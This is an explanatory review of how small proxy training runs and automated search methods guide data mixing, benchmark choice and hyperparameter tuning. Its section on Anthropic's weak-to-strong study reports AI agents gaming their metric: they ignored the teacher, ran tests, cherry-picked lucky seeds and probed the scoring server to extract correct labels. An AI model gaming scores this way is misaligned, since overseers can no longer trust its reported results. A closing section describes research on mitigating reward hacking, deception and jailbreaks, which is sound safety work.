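The average is lowest at a code share of about 45%, so the regression recommends that mixture even if no proxy trained on it.

Each task has $m+1$ unknown numbers, so the fit needs at least $m+1$ proxy runs. Chen and colleagues tried one to five times that minimum with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. The error fell in the same way for every number of domains and was close to zero at three times the minimum and above. They therefore recommend at least $3(m+1)$ runs, which is 75 for 24 domains.

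By the usual approximation, training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes $6ND$ arithmetic operations. The proxies each had 30 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens, so training 75 of them took about 7% of the compute needed to train the 1-billion-parameter target model once on 100 billion tokens.

The best type of regression depends on the number of runs. With 25 runs, a power-law formula from earlier work predicted new mixtures best, but the log-linear form was consistently better from 75 runs onward. Gradient-boosted decision trees, used in another earlier method, needed more than 118 runs. Teams have worked with anywhere from four to 512 proxies, which may explain why they have recommended different regressions. With 128 runs, the log-linear form also led to a better 1B model than the Gaussian process.

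### Why the best prediction is not the best mixture

The log-linear form is convex, so a solver can find its exact minimum. But when Chen and colleagues trained 1B models on the recommended mixtures, the exact minimum did not give the best result. They got a better model by adding a penalty for moving away from the natural mixture $p_0$, in which each domain's share matches its size:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f_i(p)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{p_{0,j}},$$

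where $n$ is the number of tasks and $\lambda=0.05$ worked best. They attribute the benefit to errors in the regression and in the step from small to large models. An exact solver will tend to pick a mixture whose predicted loss is too low by mistake, and such mistakes are probably larger for unusual mixtures. In the invented example, if code makes up 5% of the available text, the penalty reduces the recommended share of code from 45% to 38%.

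The amount of available text also limits the mixture. If the large run needs as many tokens as the whole collection contains, a 38% share of code means repeating every piece of code between seven and eight times, and heavy repetition harms training. Chen and colleagues cap the share of domain $j$ at $kN_j/R$, where $N_j$ is the number of tokens in the domain and $k$ is the permitted number of repetitions. With $k=4$, the share of code in the example cannot exceed 20%. They apply the cap only when choosing the final mixture. Capping the proxy mixtures as well produced a worse model, with a loss of 0.786 instead of 0.765, probably because the regression was then fitted to a narrower range of mixtures.

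Real collections also change during development. When a team adds 15 programming languages to 24 web topics, starting again under the $3(m+1)$ rule takes 120 runs. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the old proportions among the web topics and treating them as one domain, which leaves 16 domains and 51 runs. In their test of five updates ending with 64 domains, this method took 216 runs and improved the average loss by 11.6% over the natural mixture, while full recalculation took 832 runs and improved it by 12.2%. Part of the saving came from using fewer runs per domain. Full recalculation on a similarly small budget improved the loss by 10.8%, so reusing old proportions helped, but by less than the difference in runs suggests.

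### How small a proxy can be

The proxies are useful only if they rank mixtures in roughly the same order as the target model. Chen and colleagues trained small models and 1B-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the two rankings. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.73 for proxies with 1M parameters, about 0.89 at 15M, and 0.896 at 30M.

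Their 1M model represented each token by just 16 numbers, against 256 in the 30M model. The result largely agrees with RegMix, an earlier mixing method, even though RegMix recommended 1M proxies. Chen and colleagues examined the public RegMix code and found that its "1M" model was closer to 15M.

A rank correlation does not directly tell a developer how often a proxy will pick the better of two candidates. For scores that are roughly normally distributed, a standard conversion from a rank correlation $\rho$ is

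$$\text{share of pairs in the right order}\approx\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right).$$

A correlation of 0.73 then means that about 77% of pairs are ranked in the right order, and 0.896 means about 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. These are averages over all pairs, many of which compare a good mixture with a poor one, so two mixtures near the top are harder to rank correctly.

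### Ranking 25 corpora

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured this share directly in *DataDecide* and called it decision accuracy. They used 25 corpora, or collections of training text, including well-known public corpora and variants that changed the filtering, the removal of duplicates or the mix of sources. They trained 1,050 models, covering each corpus at 14 sizes from 4M to 1B parameters with three random seeds per combination. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, although the second and third seeds stopped early below 1B. The project took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips.

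Twenty-five corpora form 300 pairs. In each pair, the corpus with the higher average score over three runs at 1B parameters counts as the true winner. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the small models' scores favor that same corpus. It was about 80% for models with 150M parameters, so their scores put about 60 pairs in the wrong order.

| Proxy size | Training tokens | Compute, as a share of one 1B run |
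|---|---|---|
| 4M | 0.4 billion | 0.001% |
| 20M | 1.9 billion | 0.03% |
| 60M | 5.7 billion | 0.3% |
| 150M | 15 billion | 2% |
| 530M | 53 billion | 24% |

Testing all 25 corpora with 150M-parameter models takes about half as much compute as a single 1B run. Each tenfold increase in compute raised decision accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. A partly trained model predicted about as well as a smaller, fully trained model that had used the same compute.

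The averages combine very different results across the ten multiple-choice tests that Magnusson and colleagues used. Small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than the target run. HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, needed far more compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, decision accuracy rose above trivial only when the predictions came from partly trained 1B models, which save little compute.

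Part of the remaining error comes from noise in the target scores, so a proxy could score 100% against them only by luck. For some corpora, 1B runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks. If two corpora truly differ by 1 point and their runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing averages of three runs each will pick the wrong corpus about 27% of the time.

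### Why scaling laws did not do better

Ranking corpora at one small model size assumes that their order stays the same as models grow. This assumption fails when one corpus overtakes another at a larger size. A scaling law should be able to predict this, because it uses results from several small sizes to extrapolate performance at larger ones.

The basic version that Magnusson and colleagues tried has two stages. It predicts the loss $L$ on a task from the compute $C$, and then the accuracy from the loss:

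$$L(C)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+E,\qquad \text{Acc}(L)=\frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}+b.$$

The developer fits these curves to each corpus separately and picks the corpus with the highest predicted accuracy at full size. Magnusson and colleagues also tried seven variants, including some with fewer or more parameters, some that ignored early checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model), and some that predicted accuracy directly from compute. At best, the eight methods matched the decision accuracy of single-size ranking for the same compute.

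One reason is that a fit needs at least three model sizes for every corpus, while single-size ranking can use all of that compute on one larger size. Another is the size of the prediction errors. When Magnusson and colleagues fitted the basic method to every size below 1B, its predictions of accuracy at 1B were off by 3.1 points on average. The best variant was off by 2.6 points and the worst by 65.

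An error of 3 points may be acceptable when forecasting one model's score but can reverse a comparison between two. Suppose corpus A would reach 62% at full size and corpus B 60%. If the fit is 1.5 points too low for A and 1.5 too high for B, the forecasts are 60.5% and 61.5%, and B wrongly ranks first. Equal errors would cancel out, but separate fits to noisy points produce different errors. Ranking the corpora at a single small size avoids this problem because it involves no extrapolation, but it misses every case where the order reverses at full size.

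Magnusson and colleagues take the high accuracy of single-size ranking as a sign that such crossings are fairly rare. But they also saw the plotted trends cross often, and could not easily separate real crossings from noise. The scaling-law test was also limited, because it used a single ratio of tokens to parameters and made only one prediction attempt per setup, against three for single-size ranking. Better extrapolation methods could still outperform single-size ranking, since crossings do not limit them in the same way.

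### Signal and noise in a benchmark

If a small model cannot yet do a task, its accuracy may give no information about its training data. For example, on a question with four possible answers, a model trained on corpus A might give the right answer a probability of 0.10 and one trained on corpus B might give it 0.15, while both give some wrong answer 0.20. Both models get the question wrong, so they have the same accuracy on it, even though the model trained on B is closer to getting it right.

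Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer was at least as good a guide as accuracy at most small sizes. With such measures, proxies using 0.01% of the target run's compute, about as much as their 10M model used, reached over 80% decision accuracy on several well-known tests, including two programming tests on which small models' accuracy had been almost useless. The advantage faded as the proxies' compute approached the target's, and accuracy often became the better guide.

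Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell in advance which benchmarks will give reliable rankings. They define signal as the gap between the best and the worst model in a group, divided by the group's mean score:

$$\text{signal}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar m}.$$

Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, again divided by the mean. Measuring this checkpoint noise takes almost no extra compute, because the model is training anyway. To see whether it can stand in for other kinds of noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1B parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The noise from both sources correlated closely with checkpoint noise ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86).

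Suppose that scores on one benchmark range from 40% to 46%, and that a model's score moves by about 0.5 points between checkpoints. The signal-to-noise ratio is $6/0.5=12$, since the means cancel. On another benchmark, scores range from 30% to 50% but move by 4 points between checkpoints, so the ratio is $20/4=5$. The first benchmark is the better guide, even though its scores span a narrower range.

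Heineman and colleagues tested the idea on the models that Magnusson and colleagues had trained, using sizes from 60M to 750M parameters to predict the ranking at 1B. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.791, which accounts for about 63% of the variation. A developer could therefore use the ratio to discard poor benchmarks, but not to predict the exact decision accuracy of a good one.

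Switching from the usual score to bits per byte raised the ratio for most of the 30 benchmarks. The table gives the ratios for 1B models and the decision accuracy of 150M proxies in predicting the 1B ranking.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
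| HellaSwag (continuations) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

The 90% decision accuracy in the Minerva MATH row is partly the result of choosing a target that is easier to predict. Heineman and colleagues use the same measure for small and large models, so the figure means that small models predict how the large models rank in bits per byte. A developer usually wants to know which large model will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues kept accuracy as the target, and for two mathematics benchmarks no measure on the small models predicted it much better than chance. Decision accuracy rose above 80% only when they changed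 the target as well as the measure on the small models.

Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints reduces noise without changing what the test measures. With 60M proxies, averaging scores this way for both the small and large models raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%, though it changed little on most single benchmarks. Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark can also help. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points. Some of the discarded subjects may have been badly made. An earlier check had found at least 5% faulty questions in 20 subjects, and ten of those were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

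### Rankings that change with the learning rate

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every corpus at a given model size. That looks fair, but a team that trains a large model will tune the settings to the data it has chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that the proxy should therefore predict how good each corpus will be after tuning. In symbols, the aim is to find the data set $D_i$ with the smallest value of

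$$\min_{\lambda}\ \ell_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(D_i;\lambda)\big),$$

where $\theta(D_i;\lambda)$ is the large model trained on $D_i$ with settings $\lambda$, and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ is its loss on validation text.

Comparing datasets at fixed training settings can easily mislead. In one study, researchers trained GPT-2 models with 125M parameters on DCLM, a large collection of web text, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text. At one common learning rate, DCLM gave better validation loss and benchmark accuracy. At a slightly higher rate, also within the range developers normally use, the stricter version was better on both. Repeating the runs with more random seeds would not settle which corpus is better, because the answer depends on the learning rate.

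Their explanation starts from a single training step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the validation loss, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The step changes the validation loss by approximately

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}}\approx-\eta\,g_{\text{val}}^\top g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^\top Hg.$$

The first term measures how well the training data pushes the model in the direction that lowers the loss on the validation text. The second measures the effect of curvature, which can cancel part of the gain when the step is long. Because the second term grows with $\eta^2$, it hardly matters at very low learning rates but can determine the ranking at higher ones.

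Take two invented data sets. For A, $g_{\text{val}}^\top g$ is 1.0 and $g^\top Hg$ is 3,000. For B, they are 0.8 and 1,000.

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −0.0000099 | −0.0000080 | A |
| 0.0002 | −0.00014 | −0.00014 | equal |
| 0.0003 | −0.000165 | −0.000195 | B |

A developer who tests only at a learning rate of 0.0003 concludes that B is better. But A is better aligned with the validation text and might outperform B at a learning rate that suits it.

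As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the proxies with a learning rate far below the usual one. They found that, for a given model, the ranking of data sets at a tiny rate closely matched the ranking after full tuning. When both small and large models used tiny rates, their rankings were nearly identical. They also prove a version of the claim for random-feature models, which are simplified networks in which only the last layer is trained. If such a model is wide enough and the rate low enough, it will very probably put two data sets in the same order as an infinitely wide model would. The one-step formula and the proof make the remedy plausible, but neither describes the full training of a language model, so the case for it depends mainly on the experiments.

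The experiments covered 23 data recipes that differed in mixture, filtering and duplicate removal, and took more than 20,000 training runs. Each target model's settings were tuned to its own recipe. With GPT-2 at 125M parameters as the proxy and Pythia at 1B as the target, the rank correlation rose above 0.95 at the tiny learning rate, which converts to about 90% of recipe pairs in the right order. With a larger GPT-2 model as the target, three types of proxy had correlations below 0.75 at their standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low ones.

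Wang and colleagues report the rate behind the figure of 0.95 inconsistently, as $10^{-5}$ in the text but $10^{-6}$ in the caption to the plot of the same comparison. They recommend a rate one to two orders of magnitude below the standard one, which for language models usually means between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$. The standard rate for this proxy was $3\times10^{-4}$, so $10^{-5}$ fits that advice better.

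The main result may also overstate how well the method works. At a tiny learning rate, the score mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text. The validation text came from the Pile, a public collection, and ten of the 23 recipes were mixtures of parts of the Pile, so similarity to the Pile could be an unusually good guide to the final ranking in this test. This cannot be the whole explanation, because low learning rates also improved the rankings on nearly all the other measures, including benchmarks unrelated to the Pile. All runs used each piece of text only once, and the largest target model had 1B parameters.

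### What small runs cannot establish

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a way to sort these problems. They treat a choice such as adding mathematics texts as a treatment whose effect the developer wants to know. For a training recipe $\psi$, a change $a$ and an outcome $y$, that effect is

$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\mathbb E[y(a)\mid\psi]-\mathbb E[y(\varnothing)\mid\psi],$$

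the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. A cheaper experiment can get this wrong in four ways, and König and colleagues match each with a type of validity from the social sciences:

- Statistical validity is about whether the estimate is reliable, given a limited number of noisy runs. Checkpoint averaging and additional seeds improve it.
- Internal validity is about whether the change really caused the difference. It is weak when researchers compare published models that differ in both design and training data, and stronger when they train two models that differ only in the data.
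- External validity is about whether the effect carries over to the recipe that matters, such as a larger model or one with a tuned learning rate.
- Construct validity is about whether the treatment and the outcome are the intended ones. Predicting bits per byte when the aim is to solve more mathematics problems puts it at risk.

König and colleagues see external validity as the main concern with proxy models. Developers can train enough small models to get a precise estimate and can control what differs between them, but the result may still be wrong for the large model, and small runs alone cannot rule this out. König and colleagues point out that claiming a scaling law exists usually means claiming that small-model results will hold at larger sizes, which takes larger runs to test.

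Repeated data is an example of this problem. Suppose a domain contains 10 billion tokens and gets a 20% share of the training data. A proxy trained on 3 billion tokens uses 0.6 billion from the domain, each once. A large run on 1 trillion tokens needs 200 billion, so it must go through the domain 20 times. Training more proxies would not reveal the harm from this repetition. Chen and colleagues can guard against it only because they knew roughly where to set the cap from earlier experiments with repeated data.

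Abilities that appear only above a certain size are harder to predict, since smaller proxies give no information about them. Predictions also tend to fail when the training recipe changes. König and colleagues cite several studies in which a scaling law for model size and amount of data held only while the composition of the data stayed the same.

They also cite clear successes, especially in predicting the loss on held-out text as models grow. The developers of DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model accurately predicted its performance from proxies that used 1,000 times less compute. But that forecast covered only one family of models as it grew. Choosing between corpora requires comparing several such forecasts, which often differ only slightly, so an error too small to matter in one forecast can reverse the ranking of two corpora.

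A developer who cannot afford several full-size runs can still test the leading candidates at an intermediate size. Chen and colleagues trained 1B models on mixtures chosen with 30M proxies and found that the exact minimum of the regression was not the best choice. They acknowledge that checks at larger sizes would increase confidence in their findings. Olmo 3 itself has 7B and 32B versions.

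## Language models that propose the next candidate

A surrogate picks the next candidate from a set that a developer has defined, such as a range of learning rates or a list of data domains. A language model can read the results so far and write the next candidate. This candidate may be a list of settings, an instruction or a new version of the training code, so the search can reach options that the developer didn't think to list.

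Language models also draw on prior knowledge when they propose candidates. Their training text includes many discussions of which batch sizes suit graphics chips, information that a Gaussian process lacks at the start of a search. But a language model has to work out from a long list of trials in its prompt which settings helped and which made the run crash, whereas a surrogate computes its predictions from all the finished trials.

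### The autoresearch comparison

In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* project, a language-model agent repeatedly edits a small language model's training code to improve the model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, March 2026) compared nine search methods on the same task. Each trial trained a model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes on one GPU and measured bits per byte on validation text, where lower is better. Each method ran with three random seeds and got 24 hours of training time per run, not counting the time language models spent writing proposals.

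Eight of the nine methods searched the same 14 settings, including the number of layers, two batch sizes, four learning rates and the pattern of short and long attention windows. A script extracted the settings from the training code, and the team chose their ranges by hand. Many combinations exceed the 80 GB memory limit. These runs crash within about 30 seconds, and the search records a score of 100 for each, far worse than the normal score of about 1.

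One of the classical methods was CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It has no surrogate. It draws configurations from a normal distribution,

$$x\sim\mathcal N(m,\sigma^2C),$$

where $m$ is the configuration at the center, $\sigma$ is the step size, and the covariance matrix $C$ describes how the settings vary together. As results come in, CMA-ES moves $m$ towards the better configurations and adjusts $\sigma$ and $C$. If the best runs tend to combine large batches with high learning rates, later draws will tend to raise or lower both together.

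All searches started from Karpathy's configuration, which scores about 0.991. The table gives the average of the best scores from the three seeds, their standard deviation, and the share of trials that ran out of memory. Qwen 27B is an open model with 27 billion parameters.

| Method | Best score | Standard deviation | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
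| Centaur (CMA-ES with Qwen 27B) | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, Qwen 27B | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent choosing the 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

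Within the 14 settings, the classical methods clearly beat those that relied on a language model alone. LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the surrogate in Bayesian optimization, ran out of memory in nearly half its trials, and another version did so in 61%. Both versions had the full history of crashes in their prompts, yet they crashed about as often as random search. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that these models did not learn from the history which regions were unsafe, whereas TPE and CMA-ES did.

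They also argue that avoiding crashes mattered more than exploring widely. LLAMBO's results fit that claim, but a low crash rate was not enough by itself. The agent that chose the 14 settings almost never crashed because it made tiny changes to the starting configuration, which it barely improved. SMAC crashed in more than a third of its trials and still came close to TPE.

### Combining CMA-ES with a language model

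In Centaur, the hybrid that Ferreira and colleagues designed, CMA-ES proposes a configuration in every trial. In 30% of trials, the language model receives that proposal together with $m$, $\sigma$, $C$, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials, and it may replace the proposal with its own, which Qwen 27B always did. CMA-ES then updates its distribution with the result, whichever of the two chose the configuration.

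In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long attention windows in every layer and a batch size of 61. The language model switched to short windows, which use less memory, and a batch size of 64, which suits the hardware better. It also raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3, and the resulting configuration achieved the best score so far in that search. But over the whole search, the language model's proposals made up 32% of trials and 25% of improvements, so they were no more likely than the others to set a new best. The clearer benefit with Qwen 27B was consistency, as the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.0036 to 0.0005.

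Centaur's advantage over TPE is less certain. Ferreira and colleagues say that even a model with 0.8 billion parameters lets Centaur beat every classical method, but with that model Centaur averaged 0.9766 and TPE averaged 0.9768, a gap far smaller than the variation between seeds. With Claude Opus 4.6, Centaur led TPE by a more convincing 0.0029, although three seeds are still very few.

When Qwen 27B chose 80% of the configurations, the score worsened to 0.9902, close to the starting point. Ferreira and colleagues also tested shares from 10% to 50%, with two seeds for each new share, but the differences among these were too small and irregular to identify a best value.

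### Agents that edit the training code

The ninth method let the agent change anything in the training file, including the architecture and the optimizer. Each prompt contained the best version of the code so far and the history of experiments, and the agent replied with a complete new file. Being able to edit code improved Qwen 27B's score considerably, from 0.9904 to 0.9814. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770, almost the same as TPE's score. Among the weak models, the 0.8-billion-parameter model made almost no progress, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote code that failed in 87% to 94% of trials.

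The comparison covers one task, and the agents had no tools for looking up papers or analyzing code. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since, so the narrow gap between code editing and TPE may have closed or reversed.

However, stronger agents do not always use this freedom. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on ten research code repositories. An agent had four hours to rewrite the training algorithm and could run a quick test any number of times. The team then ran the code from scratch and scored the result with an evaluator that the agent could not access. On their scale, the repository's original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible score is 1.0.

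The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 attempts scored below the original algorithm. Of the 263 attempts that changed anything, 141 kept the learning procedure and adjusted things like training length and ordinary settings. These averaged 0.126, against 0.226 for attempts that changed how the model learns, for example through a new loss function. Part of that difference may reflect which systems made the bolder changes. Still, the results suggest that an agent with access to all the code will often run much the same search as TPE, but without TPE's systematic record of past trials.

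### MIPROv2: a surrogate over written instructions

For prompts, a language model is an obvious source of candidates, because nobody can list the useful instructions in advance. MIPROv2 has a language model write a set of instructions first and then uses a surrogate to search among them. It is the successor to MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, designed for systems that make several language-model calls in a row. One call might write a search query, for instance, and the next might answer a question from the documents found. The basic procedure has four steps:

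1. Run the system on training questions and keep the runs whose final answers score well. The input and output of each call in those runs become worked examples for its prompt.
2. Give a language model a summary of the data, a summary of the system and some worked examples, and have it write several instructions for each call.
3. Use TPE to choose one instruction and one set of examples for each call. Score the combination on a small random batch of questions, update TPE and repeat.
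4. At regular intervals, test the combinations with the best average scores on the full training set. Return the best of those tested in full.

Suppose a system makes two calls, each with ten instructions and ten sets of examples to choose from. That gives $10^4$ combinations, too many to test in full. If a combination is right 70% of the time, its score has a standard error of 6.5 points on 50 questions and 2 points on 500. Using batches of 50 lets TPE try ten times as many combinations with the same number of questions run, and the full tests on 500 reduce the risk of returning a combination that scored well by chance.

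The version of TPE in MIPRO models the choices jointly, so it can learn that some instructions work well only with certain examples. The first step is cruder because it treats every call in a successful run as correct, even though a system can make a mistake and still reach the right answer.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared MIPRO with simpler optimizers on seven systems built on Llama-3-8B. MIPRO did better on five, by up to 13% in accuracy. Choosing good worked examples was often essential for the largest gains, while instructions mattered more in tasks with conditional rules. MIPRO's main limitation is that the language model writes all the instructions before the surrogate search begins, so if they all fail on the same type of question, MIPRO cannot write a better one.

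### GEPA: revising instructions after reading the failures

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps writing new instructions throughout the search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start from the observation that a score of zero says little about what went wrong, while a compiler's error message or the model's written reasoning may say exactly what to fix. GEPA splits the training questions into a feedback set and a selection set, scores the original prompts on the selection set, and then repeats these steps:

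1. Choose a candidate from the pool and one of its prompts to revise.
2. Run the candidate on a small batch from the feedback set, recording its reasoning, scores and any written feedback.
3. Show this record to a language model, which works out what caused the failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same batch. If it does no better, discard it. If it improves, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.

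GEPA can also create a candidate by combining two existing ones. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set. With a batch of five and a selection set of 100, a failed revision takes ten runs of the system and a successful one takes 110, so most of the computation goes to revisions that have shown some promise.

The rule for choosing a candidate to revise is meant to keep the search from settling too early on one approach. For each question in the selection set, GEPA finds the candidates with the highest score. It drops any candidate that another one matches or beats throughout, then picks from the rest with a probability proportional to the number of questions on which each is best. Take three invented candidates and five questions:

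| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.76 |

GEPA revises A with a probability of 60% and B with a probability of 40%. A search that always revised the candidate with the best average would work only on C and might miss what makes B good at the last two questions. GEPA never revises C, because C is not the best on any single question, yet it would return C if the search stopped now. The candidate with the best average is less likely to be passed over in this way when answers are scored only as right or wrong, because it ties for best on every question it gets right.

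In one of the systems that Agrawal and colleagues tested, the original prompt for a follow-up search was one line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version was about a page long and instructed the model to look for what the first search had missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the first document gave the population of a parish and the question was about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

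GEPA's developers report an aggregate gain of 13% across their benchmarks, against 5.6% for MIPROv2. They also report that on six tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average. GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, up to 35 times as many as GEPA. Both GEPA and MIPROv2 return the candidate that scored best on the selection set, so that score is likely to be too high.

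### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which its Claude models searched for training methods. Anthropic was evaluating its own models in both studies, but it released the code so that others can repeat the work.

The first study, from April, was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on the judgments of a weaker one. Researchers use it as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, took a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. On the main data set, the task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

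$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel, sharing their findings and code. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas but still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

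The 0.97 result calls for caution because the agents could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked, which, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, effectively made the test set a selection set. Results on other data are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. The team adjusted the methods' settings for each new data set but did not change the methods.

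A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gave an improvement of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method used in that trial as the agents' most effective, but the full report gives its PGR as 0.78, so the trial did not test the winning method. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the large model's own judgments was too simple, and they warn that the agents tend to exploit features of particular models and data sets.

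The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and ignored the teacher.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which ones worked.
- Some trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next.
- Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time. If the score went up, the new answer was right.

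Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks. Limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. The team also tested on mathematics questions from a different source and on harder coding problems, but some of the tricks worked there too.

### Ten alignment failures

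*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) made the score harder to game. In the study, agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote a description of each method before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate Claude model checked the code for forbidden steps, such as training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

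For each failure, the agents knew the names of three to five benchmarks and received scores on them, but never saw the test questions. On each benchmark $b$, the team calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed,

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{original score}_b}{1-\text{original score}_b},$$

and combined the shares with a geometric mean. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that fails to improve even one benchmark scores zero.

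The agents did not know about a further benchmark that tested the same failure in a different setting. The table gives the result on the benchmarks they knew about, the setting of the withheld benchmark, and the size of the larger model the team later used to repeat the training.

| Failure | Gap closed on known benchmarks | Setting of the withheld benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Games that reward unethical choices | 2 times |
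| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent using tools | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar type of jailbreak | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | A different privacy law | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unfamiliar text-adventure games | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7 times |
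| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises over several turns | 2 times |

For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then chose the leading method with the best withheld score for later tests, so that benchmark was no longer independent. They ran these tests with Petri, a tool the main search did not depend on, in which one model plays a user who tries to provoke the failure and a judge scores the worst behavior in the conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure in conversations of one, three and five turns. The improvements on the withheld benchmarks and Petri carried over to the larger models.

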